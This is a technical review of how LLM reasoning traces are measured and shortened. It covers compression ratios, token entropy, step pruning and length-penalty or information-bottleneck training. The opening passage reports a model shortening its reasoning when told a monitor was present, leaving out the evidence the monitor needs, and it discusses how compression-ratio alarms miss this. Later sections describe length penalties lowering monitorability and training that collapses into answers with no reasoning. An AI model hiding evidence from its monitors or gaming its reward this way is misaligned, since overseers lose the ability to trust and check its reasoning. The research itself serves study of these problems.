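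Telling the model that a monitor was present could lead to it "disproportionately shortening" its reasoning in one of the tests, according to a passage that Gizmodo quotes from the card. The Stack quotes another passage, which describes shorter traces that "often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs", and some of them were empty.

Using a compression ratio as an alarm is a problem because shortening a trace raises its ratio whatever the model leaves out, so a trace without its incriminating sentence can have the same ratio as one without its routine arithmetic. An empty trace has no ratio, because its original size is zero. A monitoring system should therefore record length separately and treat an unusually short trace as a signal.

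### Reading a very low or very high ratio

Ordinary English rarely has a compression ratio below about 0.3, so a long trace with a ratio of 0.05 must contain a great deal of literal repetition. The usual cause in the published data is a loop, especially when the trace also reached its length limit. The main alternative cause is a systematic check in a fixed format, such as a list of rules that didn't apply. Compressing a trace in portions of about 8,000 bytes helps distinguish them. A portion that repeats a single phrase has a ratio of around 0.02, while a numbered list has a ratio of around 0.08 because the number changes with every item.

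Short text, dense mathematics and terse wording are common causes of high ratios, and the Astra results probably involve all three. One can rule out shortness by joining traces until every model's text has the same length. To test for dense mathematics, one can replace every digit with 0 and compress the text again. This makes numbers easy to compress, so a gap between two models that came mostly from calculations should shrink. If the gap survives both checks, terse wording is a plausible explanation, which a reader could confirm from a sample. Luo and colleagues report neither check, so it is unknown how much of Astra's higher ratio comes from its style.

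## Token-by-token entropy inside a reasoning trace

A compression ratio gives one number for a finished text, while the writing model's probabilities give one for every token, showing where the model was undecided and where the next token was almost certain. Researchers have used these probabilities to identify which parts of a trace matter and which a model could leave out. The probabilities measure the model's uncertainty but are easily mistaken for a measure of how hard the text is to read.

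### What next-token entropy measures

Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that a model gives to token $v$ just before it writes position $t$ of a trace. The next-token entropy is Shannon's formula applied to that one position:

$$H_t = \sum_{v} p_t(v) \log_2 \frac{1}{p_t(v)}$$

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that entropy is a property of the model's whole distribution over possible next tokens, not of the token it draws. Entropy can therefore be high where the model writes "so" in one sentence and low where it writes "so" in the next.

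The surprisal of the token the model wrote, $x_t$, is $\log_2 (1/p_t(x_t))$. Suppose a model is about to write the result of a division and gives "8" a probability of 0.9 and "9" a probability of 0.1. The entropy is 0.47 bits whichever digit it writes. The surprisal is 0.15 bits if it writes "8" and 3.32 bits if it writes "9", and the entropy is the probability-weighted average of the two. An unlikely token therefore raises the surprisal at that position but not the entropy.

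Entropy also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1, the same model would give "8" a probability of about 0.975, and the entropy would fall to 0.17 bits. Entropy figures from studies that used different temperatures are not directly comparable.

The invented examples below show how far the writer's uncertainty can be from the reader's difficulty.

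| Next token in the trace | Writer's entropy | Difficulty for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" or "So" after a finished calculation | High, if the model might either check its work or move on | None, since both words are easy to read |
| "vistas" for apples, after 50 earlier uses | Near zero | High for anyone without the glossary |
| The product after "101 × 4161 =" | Near zero for a model that can multiply | Easy to read but tedious to check |

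Entropy also depends on which model makes the predictions. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, ran several models over the same written solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The average entropy was about 4.2 bits per token for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 0.7 bits for Qwen2.5-1.5B, released in 2024. Both models were given the same text, so the gap doesn't reflect how easy the solutions are for a person to read. The two models divide text into tokens differently, which may explain a small part of the gap.

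Some researchers use "entropy" for a different quantity. *ENTRA* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2026) calculates it from how often each token occurs in the finished text, much as Song and colleagues did with 3-grams to measure repetition.

### Stock phrases as single tokens

Many tokens in a reasoning trace are scaffold tokens, the connectives and formatting that organise the reasoning, such as "wait" and "thus". The rest are content tokens. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish "structural" tokens, which belong to recurring phrases such as "let us verify", from "organic" tokens, which are specific to the problem and include expressions, intermediate results and changes in the direction of the reasoning.

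One study used QwQ-32B to calculate the entropy at every position in 10,000 reasoning traces, 115 million tokens in total. It also ran an algorithm that finds sequences of tokens that often occur together, and kept only those that fit a few simple patterns, such as a phrase that starts with a capital letter. These phrases covered 15.2% of all positions, and the average entropy outside them was 1.27 bits.

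From the second token of each phrase onwards, entropy was generally lower than in the rest of the text. It was 33% lower in two-token phrases, at about 0.85 bits, and 79% lower in phrases of 16 or more tokens, at about 0.27 bits. Three-token phrases were an exception, with entropy about 5% higher. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these phrases contain many tokens where the reasoning changes course.

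Once a model has started a stock phrase, it uses several tokens on predictable words. Zhao and colleagues gave each of three models 250 new tokens, each standing for a whole phrase, and fine-tuned a small part of the model to use them. The invented probabilities below show how this affects entropy.

| Way of writing "Wait, hold on" | Probabilities | Total surprisal | Surprisal per token |
|---|---|---|---|
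| Four tokens | 1/8, 1/2, 1/4, 1 | 3 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 6 bits | 1.5 bits |
| One token | 1/64 | 6 bits | 6 bits |

The information per token quadruples, but a person reading the trace sees the same 13 characters in both cases.

On five sets of mathematics problems, the models with the new tokens wrote traces with 8.1% fewer tokens on average. In a control experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same data without the new tokens, and the traces became only 0.47% shorter. Almost all of the reduction therefore came from the new vocabulary, not from the models learning to reason more briefly. If the wording is otherwise the same, 8.1% fewer tokens means about 8.8% more information per token, while information per character and the zlib ratio don't change.

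Zhao and colleagues describe the traces as complete and readable. They did not test this with readers, but the claim is plausible because the new tokens only stand for familiar phrases. Someone who sees only the text cannot tell whether the model wrote "Wait, hold on" as one token or four. If a developer reported that information per token rose after such a change, the rise would come from the tokenizer.

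The evidence about accuracy is weaker. Of the 15 combinations of model and problem set, three had accuracy statistically equivalent to the original within two percentage points, and 11 were inconclusive, mostly because the competition sets have only 30 problems. In the remaining combination, the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell by 3.3 points.

The saving was also smaller than the 15.2% coverage might suggest. Zhao and colleagues estimate the ceiling as

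$$\Delta = \rho \left(1 - \frac{h}{\log_2 |V|}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the share of positions inside the phrases, $h$ is the average entropy there and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With about 152,000 tokens in the vocabulary, $\log_2 |V|$ is 17.2 bits, so even an average of one bit inside the phrases gives a ceiling of 14%. But every phrase still costs one token. Replacing a two-token phrase saves half of its tokens, which is probably why the models came nowhere near the ceiling.

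Despite their low entropy, these phrases may indicate a good deal about how an attempt is going. Zhao and colleagues sorted the new tokens into categories such as hedging, verification and changes of strategy, and compared the order in which they appeared in correct and incorrect traces. A return to the problem statement followed by a new strategy was three times as common in correct traces, while a return followed by hedging was 2.1 times as common in incorrect ones. These are correlations across the whole set of traces, and the researchers did not test whether they could predict if a new trace would be correct.

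### Why connectives look both predictable and uncertain

Wang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They had Qwen3-8B solve problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) for 2024 and 2025 at a temperature of 1, and collected over a million tokens. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. (If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, the higher one equals 0.97 bits, close to the toss of a fair coin.)

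Many of the frequent tokens with the highest average entropy were connectives, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", or words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose". Word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest averages. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forks" because the model could go in several directions at those points. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also found many connectives among the high-entropy tokens, and reports that rewards for accuracy encourage them while pressure to write less penalises them.

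Two experiments by Wang and colleagues support the idea that forks matter. The first changed the temperature separately for high-entropy positions (the forks) and low-entropy positions. Lowering it at the forks hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere, and raising it at the low-entropy positions could make the model write nonsense. In the second, reinforcement learning updated the model using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as it did when trained on all tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on AIME 2025. Training on only the other 80% made the results clearly worse.

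The forks mostly stayed in the same places during training. Wang and colleagues found that, in the answers of a fully trained 14-billion-parameter model, 87% of its high-entropy positions were also high-entropy for the model before training. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model considerably while only modestly changing where it is uncertain.

Zhao and colleagues report that connective phrases have low entropy, while Wang and colleagues report that connectives have high entropy. Most of the conflict arises because they measured different tokens. After a finished calculation, a model may well either write "Wait" or carry on, so entropy is high at that position. Once it has written "Wait,", the words "hold on" are much more predictable. Wang and colleagues' averages include the word that opens a phrase, whereas Zhao and colleagues' reductions cover only the words that follow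 it. The classifications also differ, because Zhao and colleagues count changes of direction as organic, and many of Wang and colleagues' forks are changes of direction.

The 20% figure also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a 1,000-token trace has 200 forks, and adding phrase tokens to the vocabulary removes 81 predictable tokens. The same text now has 919 tokens, and 21.8% of them are forks.

### Separating connectives from content

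Even at a single position, a model's uncertainty can mix several choices. It may be unsure whether to write a connective at all, which connective to write, or what to say about the problem. Papamichalis and Ruane separate these with an exact formula. They choose a set of scaffold tokens in advance. Let $s$ be the total probability that the model gives to this set. Then

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^S + (1-s)\,H^C$$

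Here $H_b(s)$ is the entropy of the two-way choice between scaffold and content, called the gate. $H^S$ is the entropy among scaffold tokens, given that the next token is one, and $H^C$ is the same for content tokens. The formula follows from Shannon's condition that the uncertainties of a two-stage choice add. A connective with probability $q$ within the scaffold set has overall probability $s \times q$, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

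Suppose a model has finished a thought and gives probability 1/2 to the only sensible continuation of the calculation and 1/8 each to "Wait", "So", "Thus" and "But". Elsewhere in the trace, in the middle of a calculation, it is certain to write a number and is evenly split between 12 and 7.

| Part of the entropy | After a finished thought | In the middle of a calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, $H_b(s)$ | 1 bit | 0 |
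| Scaffold, $s\,H^S$ | 0.5 × 2 = 1 bit | 0 |
| Content, $(1-s)\,H^C$ | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 bit |
| Total | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Total entropy is higher at the finished thought, where there is no uncertainty about the mathematics, than at the position where the model might get the answer wrong. Papamichalis and Ruane derive the condition for such reversals. Let $\delta$ be the difference in content entropy between two positions and $\gamma$ the difference in the rest of the total entropy. The rankings by content entropy and total entropy disagree exactly when $\delta(\delta + \gamma)$ is negative. In the example, $\delta$ is −1 and $\gamma$ is 2, so the product is −1.

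To see how common this is in real models, they classified 71 connectives and a number of formatting tokens as scaffold. They ran each model over the GSM8K solutions and recorded its probabilities at each position. Then they took the 20% of positions with the highest total entropy and calculated how many ranked that high because of the entropy from scaffold tokens.

| Model | Gate | Scaffold | Content | Scaffold-driven share of the top 20% |
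|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 86.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.8% | 7.7% | 73.5% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 14.7% | 67.2% | 27.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.4% | 20.9% | 59.7% | 41.4% |

The three middle columns split up each model's average entropy. The scaffold-driven share was between 26% and 41% in every model trained on a large amount of mathematics or on DeepSeek-R1's output. Some of the high-entropy tokens in those models therefore mark places where a connective might come next. If positions were ranked by content entropy instead, the distilled model in the bottom row would keep only 60% of its top fifth. Content still accounts for most of the total entropy in every row.

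The formula also explains the disagreement over connectives. At the boundary between two thoughts, the gate can be uncertain even though the wording that follows is formulaic and the next calculation is already determined.

Connectives do carry information about what follows, however. Papamichalis and Ruane measured how much knowing the connective reduces uncertainty about the first content token after it. The reduction was about 1.16 bits for the distilled model, so "Wait" and "So" tend to lead to different content. A measure that ignored the scaffold would miss part of how the model chooses the direction of its reasoning.

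The split depends on a list of scaffold words chosen by judgement, but the formula holds for any list. A "content" token is any token not on the list, and the researchers do not claim that every such token contributes to the reasoning. All of the models had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

### Removing the predictable steps

Some researchers use entropy to decide what a trace could do without. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, divide a trace into steps at the blank lines and add up the next-token entropies within each step. They prove that this total, the step entropy, limits how much the step can reveal about the answer $A$:

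$$I(S_j ; A \mid \text{all other steps}) \le H(S_j \mid \text{earlier steps})$$

The left side is the information that step $S_j$ adds about the answer when every other step is known. It cannot exceed the uncertainty about $S_j$ that remains after reading the other steps, which cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains after reading only the earlier ones. A step that was certain to follow from the earlier steps therefore adds no information of its own.

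The inequality implies that a low-entropy step adds little information, but a high-entropy step may also add little, for example if the model was unsure how to phrase a remark. The proof also leaves out the work needed to get from one step to the next. The product of 101 and 4161 adds no information in this sense, because the factors already determine it, but a reader who cannot do the multiplication still needs the result.

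Long steps have higher totals just because they contain more tokens, so Li and colleagues propose dividing the total by the number of tokens. The guarantee for the total does not hold for the average. A step of 100 tokens at 0.1 bits each totals 10 bits and a step of five tokens at 1 bit each totals 5, but judged by the average, the longer step would count as less informative. Li and colleagues describe the pruning procedure in terms of the total, so it is not entirely clear which version the experiments used.

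In those experiments, a model wrote a full trace, a program replaced some of the steps with a placeholder, and the model wrote only the final answer from what was left. On 50 mathematics problems, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model held steady until Li and colleagues had removed more than 80% of the steps with the lowest entropy. Removing steps at random began to lower accuracy at 40%. Removing the highest-entropy steps lowered it immediately, and beyond 40% the model did worse than with no reasoning at all.

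Removing 80% of the steps saves far less than 80% of the text. On AIME 2025, for instance, it shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's traces by 37%. The remaining 20% of the steps therefore held 63% of the tokens. They were nearly seven times as long on average as the steps removed based on entropy, many of which were short remarks.

Results on other problem sets were mixed. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed at 88.17% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and fell from 63.3% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 79.3% to 81.5%. Each AIME set has about 30 problems, so a change of 6.7 points is two problems, and neither AIME result is strong evidence of a real difference.

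Li and colleagues also tried removing individual low-entropy tokens instead of steps, and accuracy dropped sharply once they had removed 20% of the tokens. A word such as "of" may be easy to predict, but the sentence doesn't make sense without it.

#### Copied answers

Papamichalis and Ruane found a problem with tests that give a shortened trace back to the model. Models often state the answer in their reasoning before they present it formally, so a model that gets back part of its trace may copy the answer. To measure this, they had the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model solve GSM8K problems. They kept half of the tokens in each trace, using different methods to choose them, and asked the model to answer from those. Then they repeated the test after deleting the last sentence of each trace and every restatement of the correct answer.

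| What the model received | Accuracy | Accuracy without restated answers |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trace | 75.5% | 41.2% |
| The last half | 75.1% | 39.1% |
| An unbroken block from a random place | 61.6% | 40.5% |
| Tokens with the highest content surprisal | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Tokens scattered at random | 38.7% | 12.4% |
| Tokens with the highest total surprisal | 20.2% | 8.3% |

Keeping the end of the trace worked very well before restated answers were deleted, but the last half contained the correct answer in 83% of cases, and much of the advantage came from copying it. After the deletion, no method that scored tokens one at a time beat a random unbroken block in any of the five combinations of model, problem set and length tested.

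In the bottom row, the model that had written the trace did worse with the highest-surprisal tokens than with random tokens, even though selecting by surprisal fits the most information into the available length. The model needed connected text, which includes many predictable words, so a text with more information per token is not always more useful to it.

The deletion matched exact strings, so it would miss a paraphrased answer, and it also removed some real final steps. The 34-point drop for the whole trace is therefore only a rough estimate of the copying.

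Li and colleagues did not remove restated answers either, so copying may have raised their accuracy figures. The effect may have been smaller, because a model is usually sure of its answer by the time it restates it, so the restatement should have low entropy and be among the steps the program removed. The answer could still survive in the step where the model first worked it out, but nobody has checked whether it does.

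### Whether information is spread evenly

Psycholinguists have a theory that links information per word to the difficulty of understanding. According to the uniform information density hypothesis, speakers spread information as evenly as they can so that no part of a sentence overloads the listener. One version puts the effort of processing an utterance with $N$ words at

$$\text{effort} \propto \sum_{n=1}^{N} s_n^{\,k} + cN$$

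where $s_n$ is the surprisal of word $n$, $c$ is a positive constant and $k$ is greater than 1. With $k = 2$, two words of 2 bits each cost $4 + 4 = 8$, and words of 1 and 3 bits cost $1 + 9 = 10$. The total information is 4 bits in both cases, but the uneven version takes more effort.

Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether good reasoning traces are even in this sense. They averaged the next-token entropy over each step and rescaled the averages so that the lowest in each trace was 0 and the highest 1. They used the variance of these values to measure how uneven the trace is as a whole. To measure how smooth it is from step to step, they counted the changes between neighbouring steps that were more than three standard deviations from the average change.

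On this scale, the variance is highest, at 0.25, when half of the steps are at 0 and half at 1. A trace with one extreme step among ten has a variance of only 0.09. High variance indicates a trace that divides into uncertain and confident stretches, not one where a single step holds most of the information. Correct solutions to AIME 2025 fit this pattern. Their average entropy fluctuated at the beginning and then fell almost to zero, while the average entropy of incorrect solutions stayed noisy.

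Gwak and colleagues had three models write five traces for each problem, then used each measure to pick one of the five. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen traces on AIME 2025.

| Model | All traces | Fewest jumps | Most jumps | Highest variance | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40% | 53% | 27% | 52% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33% | 39% | 36% | 37% | 27% |
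| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 69% | 63% | 70% | 66% |

They conclude that successful reasoning is smooth from step to step but uneven overall, unlike human communication. Their results support the claim about smoothness better than the one about unevenness. They tested the three models on four sets of mathematics problems, for 12 comparisons. Traces with the fewest jumps beat those with the most in ten comparisons and tied in the other two. Traces with the highest variance beat those with the lowest in only seven. Five of the reversals or near-reversals came from the two stronger or differently built models rather than the one with the largest gains.

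*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025), a shorter paper from the same month, also reports a larger gap for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. The least even traces were correct 72.2% of the time and the most even ones 64.4%.

Gwak and colleagues argue that the unevenness arises because a model reasoning for itself has no listener to pace the information for. To test this, they told two of the models to explain their reasoning to a listener. The number of jumps fell by 29% for Qwen3-8B and by 18% for the DeepSeek model, which fits the explanation. But the variance rose by 6% and 11%, respectively, when it should have fallen if the explanation were right.

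Accuracy fell by four percentage points for both models. The prompt had made the traces smoother and more uneven, a profile associated with correct answers in the earlier comparison, so that profile does not seem to be what makes the reasoning work.

The hypothesis about human speech concerns surprisal for the listener, but Gwak and colleagues measured the entropy of the model writing the trace. A smooth profile shows that the model's confidence changed gradually, but a person might still find the text baffling. The researchers warn against treating their measures as a sign that a trace is human-like or communicates well.

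## Experiments that make reasoning denser on purpose

Comparing finished models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, cannot show which part of their training made one terser than the other. Some researchers have instead pushed a single model towards shorter text and recorded how its wording and accuracy changed. Most wanted reasoning to use less compute, and a few wanted to produce text that people can't read.

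### Dropping words, merging steps and omitting steps

The three ways to shorten a trace each remove something different. The invented solutions below are for a problem in which someone has 48 apples, gives away 12 and packs the rest into boxes of 6.

| Method | Trace | What the trace no longer shows |
|---|---|---|
| None | There were 48 apples and 12 went to friends, so 48 − 12 = 36 are left. Each box holds 6, so 36 ÷ 6 = 6 boxes. | Nothing |
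| Words dropped | 48 − 12 = 36. 36 ÷ 6 = 6. | What the numbers stand for |
| Steps merged | (48 − 12) ÷ 6 = 6. | How many apples were left |
| Steps omitted | 36 ÷ 6 = 6. | Where the 36 came from |

*When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) uses separate prompts for shortening a trace. One tells a model to remove only redundant tokens, without rewriting sentences or merging or deleting steps. Another lets the model keep, delete, rewrite or merge whole steps.

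*Zipping the Thought* (Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) defines merging and omission more formally. It treats a solution as a chain of operations $f_1, f_2, \dots$ that turn a starting value $s_0$ into $s_1$, then $s_2$, and so on. An explicit trace writes $s_1 = f_1(s_0)$ and then $s_2 = f_2(s_1)$. A composed trace writes $s_2 = f_2(f_1(s_0))$, which keeps both operations but leaves out the intermediate value $s_1$. An implicit trace writes only $s_2 = f_2(s_1)$ and leaves out the step that produces $s_1$.

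A reader can check a merged step by redoing the arithmetic, but an omitted step is harder to check because the reader first has to work out the missing operation. Astra's electron count, 48+18+36=102, omits the three multiplications that produced 48, 18 and 36.

All three methods tend to raise the compression ratio because they remove text that compresses well, so the ratio can't tell them apart.

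*Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) is evidence that accuracy depends on how reasoning is shortened. In its tests on human-written GSM8K solutions, deleting the steps that made little logical progress lowered accuracy by 5.38%, while merging them into their neighbours cut 31% of the tokens with a much better trade-off. The paper concludes that these slow steps are "connective tissue" that later steps depend on. Li and colleagues had found that a model could lose most of its low-entropy steps without harm, but they studied long traces full of short remarks. A GSM8K solution is only a few sentences long, so much less of it can be removed safely.

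### Training on merged and omitted steps

Matsutani and colleagues tested how well models learn from shortened traces. They generated arithmetic problems in which each operation uses the result of the one before. All results are remainders after division by 23, so a random guess is right about 4% of the time. They trained models on problems with 8, 16 or 24 operations and tested them on problems with 32 to 104.

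The more operations each written step covered, the more training a model needed to reach the same accuracy. Repeating the same 6,000 examples 64 times helped models trained on traces with merged steps but hurt models trained on traces with omitted steps. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that omission makes a model more likely to memorise its examples. This is plausible, because a trace with omitted steps doesn't show the operation the model is supposed to learn.

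They then tested whether a model could unpack merged steps. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on traces that always handled operations in pairs. The models could then solve longer problems with an even number of operations. When the number was odd, which leaves one operation without a partner, their accuracy stayed close to the 4% expected from guessing.

Next, the researchers used outcome-based reinforcement learning on problems with 9, 11, 13 or 15 operations. The models learned to solve far longer problems than those in training, also with an odd number of operations, even though they had never seen an example of a single-operation step. The reward for correct answers had led them to split the two-operation steps they had learned in supervised fine-tuning.

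This result is evidence against the idea that outcome-based reward always pushes a model towards denser text, but it comes from a special case. Pairs alone cannot solve an odd-numbered problem, so the models had to unpack them to earn any reward, and they faced no penalty for length. The experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would lead models to unpack merged steps that already give the right answer.

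### Asking for shorter reasoning

The easiest way to get shorter reasoning is to ask for it. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, compared different instructions, such as to be concise or to leave out grammar. They found that accuracy depended mainly on the length of the response and much less on which instruction the model was given. They propose that each question has a "token complexity", the minimum number of tokens a model needs to answer it correctly.

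If question $i$ needs $\tau_i$ tokens and the model writes $L_i$, this idea predicts

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[L_i \ge \tau_i]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the response is long enough and 0 otherwise. Suppose four questions need 20, 60, 100 and 300 tokens. A model that writes 90 tokens for each gets two right. A model that writes exactly 20, 60 and 100 tokens for the first three and gives up on the last gets three right, with an average of only 45 tokens. Matching length to difficulty therefore matters more than being brief everywhere.

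If the token minimum holds, fragments are no more accurate than short ordinary sentences that use the same number of tokens. Fragments would be useful only if they fit more of the necessary work into each token.

### Rewarding brevity

Reinforcement learning can reward short reasoning directly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty that applies only to problems the model has mastered. The model attempts each problem eight times. If any attempt is wrong, the reward depends on correctness alone. If all eight are right, attempts up to the median length keep the full reward of 1. Above the median, the reward falls linearly to 0 for the longest attempt.

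Suppose the eight correct attempts have 2,000, 2,200, 2,400, 2,600, 3,000, 3,400, 3,700 and 4,600 tokens. The median is 2,800, so the four shortest attempts earn 1. The attempt with 3,700 tokens is halfway between 2,800 and 4,600, so it earns 0.5. The longest attempt earns 0, the same as a wrong answer.

They applied this to MiMo-7B-RL, Xiaomi's 7-billion-parameter model, and tested it on competition mathematics. The table shows the trade-off at different points in training.

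| Reduction in length | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 18.8% | 0.3 |
| 28.4% | 1.5 |
| 34.2% | 2.5 |
| 37.5% | 2.7 |

The training used only mathematics, but the model's answers to questions about code, science and logic also became 22% to 35% shorter. Its accuracy on code rose by 3.7 points, because some programs that had run into the length limit now fit within it.

#### How the wording changed

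The team also tracked the wording of a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. During the compression stage, the model developed what they call a "telegraphic" style, with phrases such as "cosine even, sine odd". It used words such as "but" and "however" less often, and "but" fell in both total count and share of tokens.

Most of this disappeared when the team went back to rewarding accuracy alone. The language became more human-like again and the connectives returned. The traces also grew longer. They were 21% shorter than at the start after the first compression stage, but only 10% shorter after more accuracy training and 3% shorter after a second round of both stages. The headline reduction of 20% to 40% therefore applies to a model that has just finished compression training, and a developer who continues training for accuracy may keep little of it.

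Accuracy training didn't reward ordinary wording, so the return to fuller sentences was a by-product. Writing out more steps may have made correct answers more likely, but Li, Duo and colleagues did not test this.

In *ExpThink* (2026), another method that rewards short correct answers had a similar effect on connectives. "But" fell by 79%, "Wait" by 86%, and the combined count of nine such expressions by 78.8%. The average number of steps per trace fell by 63.1%, from 218.3 to 80.6. These expressions therefore became about 43% rarer per step, so the model did not just shorten its traces evenly. Accuracy rose slightly, from 50.3% to 52.3%. Traces shrank by 79.8% on the easiest competition problems and by 65.4% on the hardest, a difference in the direction expected from Lee and colleagues' token minimum.

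#### Collapse

Every model that Li, Duo and colleagues compressed for too long eventually gave wrong answers with no reasoning before them, rather than writing gibberish.

The team attributes the collapse to the training algorithm, which scores each attempt relative to the group's average reward. In the example with eight correct attempts, the average is about 0.76. The attempt with 4,600 tokens earned 0, so its relative score is −0.76, and training makes attempts like it less likely even though its answer was right. If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the average, so training discourages none of them. A model can therefore escape the length penalty by failing consistently, and short failures fit best with the brevity that the rest of the training has taught it. The team avoided the collapse by stopping training when accuracy began to fall.

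A compression ratio would be misleading here. Very short texts have the highest ratios, so the collapsed model would appear to write the densest reasoning.

#### Effects on oversight

A length penalty could also remove text that a monitor needs. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect traces to become harder to monitor. OpenAI tracked monitorability during the training of o3 and GPT-5.1 and found little loss on average. On some tasks that the model could manage with less reasoning, such as science questions with a hint to the answer in the prompt, the traces became shorter and monitorability fell. Length penalties could explain this, but the same pattern would appear if the model needed fewer written steps.

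*Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL*, a LessWrong post, describes a more controlled test in which the experimenters trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems and penalised the length of correct answers. The model became more inclined to take shortcuts, and it refused more requests in tests involving fraud and deception. The experimenters found no critically bad side effects overall.

### Charging for bits instead of tokens

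A flat length penalty charges the same for every token, whether it belongs to an essential calculation or a remark that the model could drop. Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, replaced it with a price in bits. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the trace and $Y$ the correct answer. Their objective is

$$\max\; I(Z; Y \mid X) - \beta\, I(X; Z)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. The first term measures how much the trace adds about the answer for a reader who already has the prompt. The second measures how much information the trace carries from the prompt, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the training penalises it. Researchers call this a Conditional Information Bottleneck. The condition on $X$ matters because a language model can still see the prompt while writing its answer, so the trace doesn't need to repeat it.

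Nobody can calculate either term exactly for a real model. Massoli and colleagues replace the first with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For the second they use an upper bound:

$$I(X;Z) \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \frac{1}{Q(z_t \mid z_{<t})}\Big] - H(Z \mid X)$$

$Q$ is a separate language model that stays fixed during training. It predicts each token $z_t$ from the earlier part of the trace, without seeing the prompt. The sum is the total surprisal of the trace under $Q$, and its average is the cross-entropy. The reward uses only this part, because the training algorithm can handle the remaining entropy term separately:

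$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \beta \sum_t \log \frac{1}{Q(z_t \mid z_{<t})}$$

At $\beta = 0.00005$, the smaller of the two main settings, the penalty for a 5,000-token trace with an average surprisal of 1 nat per token is 0.25, a quarter of the reward for a correct answer.

The gap in the upper bound is the KL divergence between the model's distribution over traces and $Q$'s. A model that drifts into its own code is therefore penalized for the drift as well as for the information.

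#### New abbreviations under the two prices

Massoli and colleagues prove that a flat length penalty is a special case of their objective. If $Q$ gives all $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, the penalty is $\log |V|$ for every token, common or rare. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, that is 17.2 bits per token.

An invented example shows how the two measures treat a new abbreviation. Suppose a model keeps referring to "the remaining apples", which takes three tokens, and could call them "vista" instead, which takes one. Under an ordinary language model $Q$, the phrase might take 5 bits the first time and 4 bits each time after that. "Vista" might take 15 bits the first time because it is very unexpected, then 3 bits per use because it is already in $Q$'s context.

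| Uses in the trace | Phrase, flat price (bits) | "Vista", flat price (bits) | Phrase, language-model price (bits) | "Vista", language-model price (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6 | 17.2 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 258 | 86 | 21 | 27 |
| 20 | 1,032 | 344 | 81 | 72 |

The flat penalty always favours the private word, for which it is a third of the penalty on the phrase. The language-model penalty is higher for the private word until its eleventh use, when it is the same for both. It therefore discourages occasional abbreviations but may still favour a private word that the model uses all the time.

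Both penalties miss some changes. A flat penalty wouldn't encourage DeepSeek's "Dg" for "dog", which takes more tokens than the full word. It would reward the single-token phrases that Zhao and colleagues added to the vocabulary, even though the phrases carry the same information as before. Neither penalty would discourage a model from writing "verified" when it means "looks plausible", because "verified" is short and ordinary.

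The language-model penalty also does little to discourage loops. Once a model has repeated a sentence several times, $Q$ predicts the next copy almost perfectly, so that copy adds almost nothing to the penalty. A flat penalty applies in full to every repetition.

#### Results with the language-model price

Massoli and colleagues trained several small models, using versions of Qwen2.5 as $Q$. With the smaller $\beta$ and a $Q$ of 1.5 billion parameters, DeepScaleR-1.5B's traces became about 24% shorter on five sets of mathematics problems, and its average accuracy rose from 44.8% to 46.3%. With a $Q$ of 7 billion parameters, the traces shrank by half and accuracy was 44.7%.

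The most informative comparison was with models trained under a flat penalty, whose average trace lengths matched to within a few percent. With the language-model penalty, DeepScaleR-1.5B scored 3.9 points higher at one setting and 2.8 points higher at another, and a second model, DLER-1.5B, scored 1.6 points higher. Phrases that mark redundant reasoning were also 38.5% rarer per token in DeepScaleR's traces, and 50% rarer in DLER's, than in traces from the most accurate flat-penalty models.

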